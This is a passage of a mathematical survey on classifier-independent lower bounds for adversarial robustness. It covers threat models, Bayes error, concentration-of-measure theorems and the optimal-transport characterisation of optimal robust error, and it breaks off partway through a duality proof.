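# Lower bounds on adversarial robustness from optimal transport and data geometry

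## Adversarial examples and the search for an unavoidable error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a classifier that had named the object correctly names something else. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, and stronger attacks have broken most of them. This raises the mathematical question of whether, for a given kind of data, there is an error rate under attack that no classifier can get below, whatever its design or training. Several theorems establish such a limit for particular data and particular attackers, but they differ in how they define an adversarial example and in what sense a lower error is impossible.

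### What the attacker may do

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, classified correctly. They used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to each photograph that would produce a chosen wrong label. AlexNet labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich", although the changes were invisible to the eye. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

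Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the same researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1. This left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, computed for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

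A theorem about such attacks has to fix what the attacker may do, and the usual name for that specification is a threat model. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, put it in general form: each input $x$ has a neighbourhood $N(x)$, the set of altered inputs the adversary can reach from it. Most work takes a ball,

$$N(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\},$$

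where the radius ε is the perturbation budget. The L2 norm measures the change by ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the coordinate changes. The L-infinity norm looks only at the largest single coordinate change, so an L-infinity adversary may alter every pixel at once provided that no pixel moves by more than ε.

L-infinity and L2 budgets are not comparable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's classification of a photograph with an L-infinity budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 coordinates, and moving each of them by 0.007 gives an L2 distance of $0.007\sqrt{3072}$, about 0.39. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $w_i$, an adversary with L-infinity budget ε can shift that sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$,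 which grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed.

A norm ball is convenient and explicit, but Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. It also makes the adversary very strong, because the definitions below require only that a harmful perturbation exists, even if finding it might take more computing power than anyone has.

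### Clean error, robust error and the best possible

Write $X$ for a random input, $Y$ for its label and $f$ for a classifier. The clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that $f$ gets wrong. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes $f$ output a label other than the original one:

$$R_0(f)=P[f(X)\ne Y],\qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=P[\exists\,x'\in N(X): f(x')\ne Y].$$

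The adversary may leave an input alone, so $R_0(f)\le R_\varepsilon(f)$, and a larger budget can only raise the robust error.

Attacks and certificates bound the robust error of one classifier, but they don't show how low a different network's robust error could be. An attack that succeeds on 40 percent of inputs proves that the network's robust error is at least 40 percent. A certificate proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, which gives an upper bound on the robust error.

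For clean error, statistics has long had a quantity that covers all classifiers at once. The Bayes error is the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach on a given distribution. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, illustrate it with a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If 70 percent of such pictures show cats, the best available answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30 percent of the time. With two classes, and with $\eta(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ belongs to class 1, averaging over inputs gives

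$$R_0^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(X),\,1-\eta(X)\}\big].$$

The Bayes error is tiny on familiar image benchmarks. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites an error of 0.05 percent for a modern network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, so the Bayes error there is unlikely to be much higher. Ambiguous pictures therefore explain almost none of the error under attack, and any unavoidable part of that error must come from the adversary.

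The optimal robust error carries the same idea over to attacked inputs:

$$R_\varepsilon^*=\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f),$$

where $f$ ranges over every measurable classifier, which in practice means every rule one could write down. At a budget of zero it is simply the Bayes error, as Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, point out. A classifier-independent lower bound is any number that provably lies at or below $R_\varepsilon^*$. Such a bound holds for neural networks, decision trees and methods nobody has invented yet, because restricting the choice of classifiers can only make the best one worse. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, recommend it for this reason as a benchmark for robust training.

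The optimal robust error can exceed the Bayes error even when the data occupy only two points on a line. Suppose two classes are equally common, with every input of class A at 0 and every input of class B at 1. The Bayes error is zero. If an adversary can move each input by up to ε = 0.4, a cut-off at 0.5 still makes no errors, because A's inputs reach only 0.4 and B's only 0.6. If ε = 0.6, the adversary can move either input to 0.5. Any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the classes, so the optimal robust error is one half. Pydi and Jog (2022) state in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, in general, a robust error of zero is possible only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

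### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The formula for robust error compares the classifier's output on the altered input with the label of the original input. Other papers define robust error differently, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. Let $c(x)$ be the true label of $x$.

- Changed prediction: $f(x')\ne f(x)$. The truth plays no part. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper about computing very small perturbations, uses this one.
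- Error region: $f(x')\ne c(x')$. The classifier must be wrong about the altered input as it now is.
- Corrupted instance: $f(x')\ne c(x)$. The classifier must fail to recover the label the input had before the attack.

Suppose an object counts as large if it is at least 10 cm long, a classifier puts the cut-off at 12 cm, and the adversary can change the length by up to 1 cm. The table shows whether an adversarial example exists for several objects. The last row uses a perfect classifier instead.

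| Classifier's cut-off | Original length | Changed prediction | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 9.5 cm | no | yes | no |
| 12 cm | 10.5 cm | no | yes | yes |
| 12 cm | 12.5 cm | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 cm (perfect) | 10.5 cm | yes | no | yes |

In the top row, the adversary stretches a small object to 10.2 cm. The object is now large, but the classifier still labels it "small", which is wrong for the new object but right for the original. In the bottom row, the adversary shrinks a large object to 9.8 cm. The perfect classifier correctly labels it "small", but this counts as a failure under the corrupted-instance definition.

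The two definitions can give very different measures of a rule's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output yes when every bit on some list equals 1, applied to random strings of bits. Suppose the true rule lists three bits and the learned rule lists those three and seventeen more. Changing the learned rule's prediction takes ten bit flips on average, because about half of its twenty bits start at 0. Moving an input into the error region, where the learned rule is wrong, takes only about one and a half flips on average, because setting the three true bits to 1 makes the correct output yes while the learned rule almost always still outputs no.

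All three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that accurate image classifiers with small perturbation budgets come close to meeting these conditions in practice. The choice of definition still matters a great deal in the theorems. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, so its robust error under the error-region definition is zero at any budget, and no theorem that uses this definition can rule out a perfectly robust classifier. The robust error $R_\varepsilon$ defined above uses the corrupted-instance definition, and it can be positive even for a classifier that is never wrong on clean inputs.

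### A floor, a conditional bound and a trade-off

People often summarize results in this field as "adversarial examples are unavoidable", which blurs together three different statements.

A floor on robust error is a number $b>0$ such that $R_\varepsilon(f)\ge b$ for every classifier $f$. The two points at 0 and 1 have a floor of one half at a budget of $\varepsilon=0.6$. Because the floor applies to every classifier, better training cannot bring the robust error below it.

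A conditional bound gives a minimum robust error for any classifier whose clean error is at least a certain amount. Diochnos and colleagues proved one for strings of $n$ bits, all equally likely. Whatever the task, if a classifier errs on 1 percent of strings, an adversary who may flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits (roughly 117 when $n$ is 10,000) can raise its error to 50 percent. But they use the error-region definition, under which a classifier with no clean error has no robust error either. The result therefore sets a minimum error for all classifiers only if there is a separate reason why clean error cannot fall below 1 percent.

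There is a trade-off between a classifier's clean error and its robust error if, beyond some point, lowering one raises the other. In one example, 40 percent of inputs lie at 0 on a line and another 40 percent at 1, all of class A, while the remaining 20 percent lie at 0.5 and belong to class B. The adversary can move each input by up to 0.6. A classifier with zero clean error must label 0.5 as B. The adversary can then move every A to 0.5 and every B to 0, which makes the robust error 100 percent. A classifier that labels everything A has a clean error of 20 percent and a robust error of 20 percent, the lowest possible under attack. Eliminating the clean error therefore raises the robust error from 20 to 100 percent.

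A floor on robust error does not imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the same classifier can minimize both clean and robust error. In the earlier example, with points at 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.6, a classifier with its cut-off at 0.8 has zero clean error. An attacker can make it misclassify every B but no A, so its robust error is one half, which equals the floor.

### Pairing one class with another

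The most exact floors come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. It starts from a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs the points of two distributions and leaves each distribution unchanged. Let there be two possible inputs, $a$ and $b$. Class 1 produces $a$ with probability 0.7 and $b$ with probability 0.3. Class 2 produces them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Many couplings fit these numbers, and two of them look like this:

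| Class 1 point, class 2 point | Drawn independently | Cheapest pairing |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $a$ | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| $b$, $a$ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| $b$, $b$ | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Charge 1 for each pair of different points and nothing for a pair of identical ones. The independent coupling then costs 0.62 on average and the other costs 0.50. No coupling does better, since class 1 has 0.7 of its probability at $a$ and class 2 can match only 0.2 of it there. The optimal transport cost is this lowest average, in symbols

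$$C(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}[c(x,x')],$$

with π ranging over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$, and $c$ the price of a pair.

With the pairwise cost used here, the transport cost is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. In this case it is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, attained at $a$. For two equally common classes, it determines the Bayes error, which is $\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.25$. A direct count confirms this, since the best classifier answers "class 1" at $a$ and "class 2" at $b$, and so gets 20 percent of class 2 and 30 percent of class 1 wrong. An adversary changes only the pairwise costs, making the cost of a pair zero if it can turn both points into the same input. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the same formula, applied to the new transport cost, gives the optimal robust error.

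### Four accounts of where the vulnerability comes from

The theorems and experiments support four rival views. On the concentration view, almost every input in high-dimensional data lies close to any sizeable set of mistakes, so adversarial examples are inevitable. On the transport view, the unavoidable error can be computed from the data and the adversary's budget and may well be zero, and any conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the data. On the embedding view, adversarial examples arise because data occupy a thin surface inside a much larger input space, which leaves a classifier's behaviour off that surface largely unconstrained. On the learning-failure view, classifiers that are both accurate and robust exist, but training does not find them. Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated this position in 2014 when they observed that a large enough network can represent a robust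 function but that standard training does not require it to.

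## The case that high-dimensional data make adversarial examples inevitable

The concentration view relies on the counterintuitive fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, any region holding 1 percent of the probability lies within a short distance of nearly all the rest. Paul Lévy had worked out the case of the sphere by 1951, and in 2018 several research groups applied the idea to classifiers.

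### How a small error set reaches most inputs

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the inputs and $E$ the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, so that $\mu(E)$ is its clean error. The expansion $E_\varepsilon$ contains every point within distance ε of $E$, and $\mu(E_\varepsilon)$ is the robust error under the error-region definition. The concentration function describes how slowly a large set can expand:

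$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}.$$

The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than ε from a set holding at least half of the probability. Metric concentration means that α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows.

A useful classifier's error set has probability far below one half, so the definition doesn't apply to it directly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, handle this case with a short argument. Suppose $\mu(E)>\alpha(\varepsilon_1)$.

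1. The expansion $E_{\varepsilon_1}$ holds more than half of the probability. If it did not, its complement $S$ would hold at least half, and all but $\alpha(\varepsilon_1)$ of the probability would lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of $S$. Since $E$ holds more than $\alpha(\varepsilon_1)$, some point of $E$ would lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of some point of $S$. That point of $S$ would then belong to $E_{\varepsilon_1}$, which contradicts the choice of $S$.
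2. Now $E_{\varepsilon_1}$ is large enough for the definition of α, so expanding it by a further $\varepsilon_2$ gives $\mu(E_{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2})\ge 1-\alpha(\varepsilon_2)$.

The argument makes no assumption about the shape of $E$ or how the classifier came to have it. Its strength depends on how fast α falls for the data.

### The Gaussian case

An isoperimetric inequality identifies the sets that expand least. The classical one states that, among all bodies of a given volume, the ball has the smallest surface. For the standard Gaussian distribution, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the sets that expand least are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a single standard normal variable. If $\mu(E)=\Phi(a)$, then

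$$\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi(a+\varepsilon),$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space.

An error set with probability 1 percent expands to probability at least $\Phi(\varepsilon-2.326)$ under a perturbation budget of ε, since $\Phi(-2.326)=0.01$. The half-space of inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.326 attains this bound, because the adversary's best move is to raise the first coordinate by ε. A budget of 2.33 reaches half of all inputs, and 4.65 reaches 99 percent.

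Those numbers do not depend on the dimension $n$, but the size of the perturbation relative to the input does, because a typical Gaussian input has length close to $\sqrt n$. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a 32-by-32 colour picture, that length is about 55, so a perturbation of 2.33 is only 4 percent of it. In 100 dimensions, the same perturbation would be 23 percent of the input's length.

| Clean error | Budget that reaches half of all inputs | Budget that reaches 99% | First budget as a share of typical length, 3,072 dimensions |
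|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.05 | 6.7% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 7.08 | 8.6% |

Cutting the clean error from 1 percent to one in a million only about doubles the perturbation budget the adversary needs, so the argument looks discouraging for anyone who hopes to eliminate adversarial examples through training.

But the calculation holds the clean error fixed as the dimension grows, and geometry alone doesn't justify that. If two Gaussian classes have means $2c\sqrt n$ apart for a constant $c$, the best classifier errs with probability $\Phi(-c\sqrt n)$, which shrinks exponentially in $n$. The adversary then needs a budget of $c\sqrt n$ to cause errors on half of the inputs, which is the same fraction of a typical input's length in every dimension.

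### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on data with unambiguous classes. One class is distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A classifier that separates the classes by whether an input's length is above or below 1.15 makes no mistakes and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15.

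They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. Next they searched for errors by moving a point in gradient steps, returning it to its own sphere after each step so that its true label could not change. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

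Their theorem concerns the average distance $d(E)$ from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake. If the classifier gets a share $p\ge\tfrac12$ of that sphere right, then

$$d(E)\le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

They only sketch the proof, which moves the Gaussian argument to a sphere. The error set farthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is nearly normal with variance $1/n$, so almost all points lie close to the equator. A cap holding 1 percent of the surface therefore comes within about $2.33/\sqrt n$ of the equator. That distance is 0.10 in 500 dimensions, and it would rise to about 0.23 if the error rate were one in ten million.

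Gilmer and colleagues then compared the theorem with 60 trained models of three designs. Whenever the clean error was large enough to measure, the distance to the nearest mistake was close to the maximum the theorem allows, so these networks were about as robust as any classifier with the same error rate could be.

The bound becomes infinite at $p=1$, which one of their networks achieved. Its hidden units square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. After training on 50 million points, every coefficient fell in the range that separates the spheres, so there were no errors for an attack to find. With a million training points, the same design also made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were out of range and adversarial examples existed. When training started from a perfect solution, a thousand ordinary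 training steps brought errors back, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the spheres result applies even to an optimal classifier, but the squaring network contradicts this. On this data set, whether a classifier makes any errors depends on training. If it does, the geometry forces those errors to be close to correctly classified points.

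### Lévy families and the "no free lunch" theorem

The sphere and the Gaussian belong to a much larger collection. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces of growing dimension $n$ in which

$$\alpha_n(\varepsilon)\le k_1 e^{-k_2 n\varepsilon^2},$$

with constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that don't depend on $n$. This normally presupposes a scale on which two random points are about 1 apart. Putting this into the two-step argument, Mahloujifar and colleagues find that an adversary can raise the robust error to $1-\gamma$ with any budget above

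$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu(E))}+\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2\,n}}.$$

The budget shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed clean error. It still tends to zero if the clean error falls with dimension, as long as the error falls slower than exponentially.

Their list of such families includes the cube, the solid ball, the permutations of $n$ objects, and every distribution with independent coordinates when distance means the number of coordinates changed. For independent coordinates, an inequality of Michel Talagrand gives $\mu(E_b)\ge 1-e^{-b^2/n}/\mu(E)$, where $b$ is the number of changes. With 10,000 coordinates and a clean error of 1 percent, about 230 changes are enough to produce an error on half of the inputs, and about 300 are enough for 99 percent. The earlier result of Diochnos and colleagues needed only 117 changes for half of the inputs but covered only equally likely strings of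 bits. Independence is a strong assumption, and photographs violate it badly because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the list of spaces by a condition on each class. Let $\mu$ now be the distribution of inputs in class $k$. The condition, Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, requires that every other distribution $\nu$ satisfy

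$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)}.$$

Here $W_2$ is the square root of the optimal transport cost when the cost function is squared distance, and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far ν departs from μ. Transport is used here to compare a class with distorted copies of itself, not with a second class.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $B$ be the inputs that the classifier labels as something other than $k$. Restrict the class to $B$, and separately restrict it to the points farther than ε from $B$. Any pairing of these two distributions joins points at least ε apart, so their $W_2$ distance is at least ε. The relative entropy of a class restricted to a set $A$ is $\ln(1/\mu(A))$. Going from one restricted distribution to the other by way of μ, the triangle inequality gives

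$$\varepsilon\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\mu(B)}}+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{1-\mu(B_\varepsilon)}}.$$

Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the first term on the right. Once ε exceeds $\varepsilon_0$, the classifier gets at most a fraction $\exp(-(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2/2\sigma^2)$ of the class right under attack. For a clean error of 1 percent, $\varepsilon_0$ is 3.03σ. The exact Gaussian argument gives a budget of 2.33σ to reach half of the inputs, so the general method is a little looser.

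The condition holds for Gaussians of any shape, for uniform distributions on spheres, and for the output of any generator that stretches distances by a limited factor. For a Gaussian, σ is the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most, so the bound is weak for any class that varies widely in even one direction. Handwritten digits vary mainly along a few directions. This let Gilmer and colleagues construct an error set that contains 1 percent of MNIST at an average L2 distance of 6.59, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network's errors.

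Dohmatob also states a corollary for L-infinity attacks, in which the critical budget shrinks by a further factor of $\sqrt n$, but the corollary is wrong. Its proof treats every perturbation of L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ as one that changes no coordinate by more than ε, when a perturbation of that length can change a single coordinate by $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. The Gaussian half-space is a counterexample. An L-infinity adversary can raise the first coordinate by at most ε, so the error is $\Phi(\varepsilon-2.326)$ in every dimension. In 3,072 dimensions at ε = 0.11, the corollary implies a robust error of at least 99 percent, but the half-space's robust error is 1.3 percent. The extra factor is real for error sets whose boundary is perpendicular to the diagonal of the space, because small changes to all the coordinates then add up, but a classifier need not have an error set of that kind.

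In Dohmatob's theorem, $\varepsilon_0$ rises as the clean error falls, so the theorem permits more robustness when a classifier is more accurate. The same holds for the bounds of Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al. None of these bounds describes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although the phrase "no free lunch" in Dohmatob's subtitle suggests one.

These bounds depend on a classifier's clean error and imply no limit on robustness when that error is zero. If the Bayes error were above zero, they would limit the robustness of every classifier. For Gaussian inputs, even a Bayes error of 0.05 percent would let an adversary cause errors on half of all inputs with a perturbation budget of 3.29, about 6 percent of a typical input's length in 3,072 dimensions.

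### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the changed-prediction definition to drop the assumption that the classifier makes some errors on clean data. They assume that a generator $g$ turns a vector $z$ of $d$ standard normal numbers into an image, as many image-generating networks do. The simplest version of their theorem also assumes that $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$.

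Consider all the vectors $z$ whose images the classifier labels as something other than class $i$, and let $\Phi(a_i)$ be their probability. By the Gaussian inequality, expanding this set by $\eta/L$ gives it probability at least $\Phi(a_i+\eta/L)$. A step of length $\eta/L$ in $z$ moves the image by at most η. Adding up the classes, the share of images that have a differently labelled image within η is at least

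$$\sum_i\big[\Phi(a_i+\eta/L)-\Phi(a_i)\big].$$

Half of all images lie within $0.67L$ of a change of label when there are two equally common classes, and within $0.36L$ when there are ten. If the generated images have about the same norm as the vectors $z$ that produce them, roughly $\sqrt d$, these distances are small compared with that norm whenever $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. The bound is exact if the classifier divides the space of $z$ in two with a flat boundary and $g$ scales every distance by the same factor.

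A further result is that if two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, most images have a small perturbation that changes the answers of both. This fits the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Leaving the set of images that $g$ can produce also needn't help the adversary much, because any classifier can be modified to first replace its input with the nearest image in that set. An unrestricted attack on the modified classifier needs at least half the distance that an attack within the set needs.

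Fawzi and colleagues evaluated the bound using a generator with $d=100$ trained on CIFAR-10. It implies that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images change label under a perturbation no larger than 10 percent of the average image norm. The distance they measured was about 0.02 percent for a standard network and 0.2 percent for one trained on adversarial examples. Even the adversarially trained network was therefore about 50 times less robust than the theorem allows. The bound is informative, but it leaves most of the observed vulnerability unexplained.

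The assumption of a smooth generator is also stronger than it looks. The theorem holds for any way of labelling images, including the correct one, so if $L$ is small enough for the bound to be alarming, most images have a close neighbour that truly belongs to another class. Fawzi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that either small perturbations can fool people too or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input. The theorem does not cover a model that uses a separate generator for each class, because the jump from one generator to another isn't smooth.

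### The hypercube theorem

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, dispensed with generators and worked in the space of images itself, the cube $[0,1]^n$ of all possible pixel values. Let class $c$ have a probability density on the cube that never exceeds $U$, and let the classifier assign at most half of the cube's volume to $c$. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

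$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it binds perfect classifiers as well.

The proof transfers the Gaussian inequality to the cube. Applying Φ to every coordinate of a Gaussian vector produces a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$. A set that fills half of the cube therefore expands to a volume of at least $\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)$. The standard estimate for the normal tail is

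$$1-\Phi(x)\le \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{x\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

and setting $x=\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon$ gives $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ for the volume left over. This is the most that the safe inputs can fill, and a density of at most $U$ turns that volume into a probability.

The published statement has $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}$ in place of $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report as a typo. The error comes from the appendix, which quotes the tail estimate without the ½ in the exponent. The printed version is false for the set of images whose average pixel value is at most one half. This set fills half of the cube, and in 3,072 dimensions roughly $2\times10^{-12}$ of the cube lies more than 2 away from it, about twice what the printed formula allows. When $U$ is large, the misprint makes the necessary budget look too small by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

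The volume condition is necessary because the proof expands the set of inputs that do *not* receive label $c$, and this set must start with at least half of the cube. Without the condition, the theorem would fail for a classifier that assigns $c$ to every input, which is perfectly robust on class $c$. At most one class can take up more than half of the cube, so the theorem applies to all the others. With $K$ equally common classes of bounded density, this gives a lower bound on every classifier's robust error, and the bound approaches $1-1/K$ as ε grows.

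The bound on density, $U$, matters far more in practice. For a class that fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and a budget of 1 puts at least 99.3 percent of inputs at risk. If the class is instead spread evenly over pixel values from 0 to ½, it fills only $2^{-n}$ of the cube, so $U=2^n$. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem's lower bound on the share of inputs at risk then stays below zero until the budget ε reaches about 26. That guarantee is worthless, because a budget of 8 would let the adversary turn a typical picture of this class into flat grey. The theorem gives no useful guarantee when a class is localized, meaning that most of its probability lies in an exponentially small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the image classes they measured were localized.

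If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little random noise, which makes the density finite. The theorem then applies, but it doesn't give a useful bound because the thickened class still occupies an exponentially small volume.

They also argue against blaming dimension itself. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by $b^2$ and the L2 length of each picture by $b$. A robust classifier for the small digits works on the large ones if each block is first averaged, and a robust classifier for the large digits works on the small ones if they are first enlarged. The best achievable robustness therefore also grows by a factor of exactly $b$, so the extra dimensions make no difference relative to the length of the pictures. In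 their experiments, ordinary training produced networks that were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but networks trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted scaling.

The result depends heavily on the norm. If the adversary can choose which pixel values to change but can change only a limited number, a companion theorem shows that changing 128 of 3,072 values is enough to put 99 percent of an evenly spread class at risk. The cube theorem is weak for L-infinity attacks, where a budget of 0.03 per pixel guarantees only that a set filling half of the cube expands to 53 percent of it. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets do expand this slowly, so a better proof would not improve the bound.

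A bounded density also limits how far apart the classes can be. If two classes have densities of at most $U$, each occupies at least $1/U$ of the cube, and the two-step argument then shows that their class separation is at most about $2\sqrt{\ln U/\pi}$. For $U=1{,}000$ that is just under 3, or roughly 0.05 per pixel in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose that one class consists of all pictures with an average pixel value below one half and the other of all the rest. The theorem shows that at least 98 percent of each class lies within a distance of 1 of the boundary. But an adversary who moves a picture across that boundary changes its true class, so a perfect classifier is right to change its answer.

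## The case that the unavoidable error is a transport cost between two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues start from pairs of inputs, whereas most of the concentration bounds start from mistakes that a classifier already makes. If an adversary can alter two inputs of different classes into the same third input, every classifier fails on at least one of them. Collecting as many separate pairs as possible gives a lower bound on robust error, and for two classes the best such bound equals the optimal robust error.

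### From conflicting pairs to a transport cost

Suppose two classes are equally common, with inputs distributed as $P$ in class 1 and as $Q$ in class 2. Two inputs conflict if their neighbourhoods share at least one point. The cost of pairing them is

$$c_\varepsilon(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } N(x)\cap N(x')\ne\varnothing,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the neighbourhoods are norm balls, two inputs conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because each can then move up to ε to reach the midpoint between them. Write $C_\varepsilon(P,Q)$ for the optimal transport cost with this price. It is the smallest share of non-conflicting pairs in any coupling of the two classes. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues is

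$$R_\varepsilon^*=\tfrac12\big(1-C_\varepsilon(P,Q)\big).$$

In the earlier example with one class at 0 and the other at 1, the only coupling pairs the two points. Its cost is 1 at ε = 0.4 and 0 at ε = 0.6, which agrees with the robust errors of 0 and 1/2 found for those values.

The theorem holds for any two distributions on a complete, separable metric space, provided that the neighbourhoods are closed, never empty, and do not jump outward when an input moves slightly. These conditions replaced an assumption in the proof that Bhagoji and colleagues submitted. A reviewer noticed that the assumption forced the data to be discrete, although the inequality that gives the lower bound held without it.

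### Why the formula is exact

One half of the proof turns a coupling into an attack. Take any coupling of the two classes.

1. When the adversary receives an input $x$ from class 1, it draws a partner $x'$ from class 2 according to the coupling.
2. If the two conflict, the adversary replaces $x$ with a point that both can reach, chosen by a fixed rule. Otherwise it leaves $x$ alone.
3. It treats inputs from class 2 in the same way, drawing partners from class 1.

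Each conflicting pair now contributes the same altered input to both classes, with the same probability. Any label the classifier gives that input is right for one class and wrong for the other. If a share $s$ of the pairs conflict, the classifier's error under this attack is therefore at least $s/2$. The minimum-cost coupling has $s=1-C_\varepsilon(P,Q)$, which gives the lower bound. The randomized attack does not depend on the classifier, so the same attack works against every classifier.

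The other half has to produce a classifier that reaches the bound, and it uses the dual of the transport problem. Kantorovich duality, a standard theorem, says that the optimal transport cost equals the largest possible value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}[v(x')]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[u(x)]$$

over pairs of functions with $v(x')-u(x)\le c_\varepsilon(x,x')$ for all $x$ and $x'$. Such functions are called potentials.

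Every classifier defines a pair of potentials, $u$ and $v$. The 
potential $u(x)$ is 0 if the classifier answers "class 1" throughout the neighbourhood of $x$, and 1 otherwise. The potential $v(x')$ is 1 if it answers "class 2" throughout the neighbourhood of $x'$, and 0 otherwise. The difference $v(x')-u(x)$ is 1 only when the classifier gives one label throughout the first neighbourhood and the other label throughout the second. The neighbourhoods then cannot intersect, so the cost is also 1 and the constraint holds. The average of $u$ is the robust error on class 1 and the average of $v$ is the robust accuracy on class 2, so the dual objective equals one minus twice the classifier's robust error.

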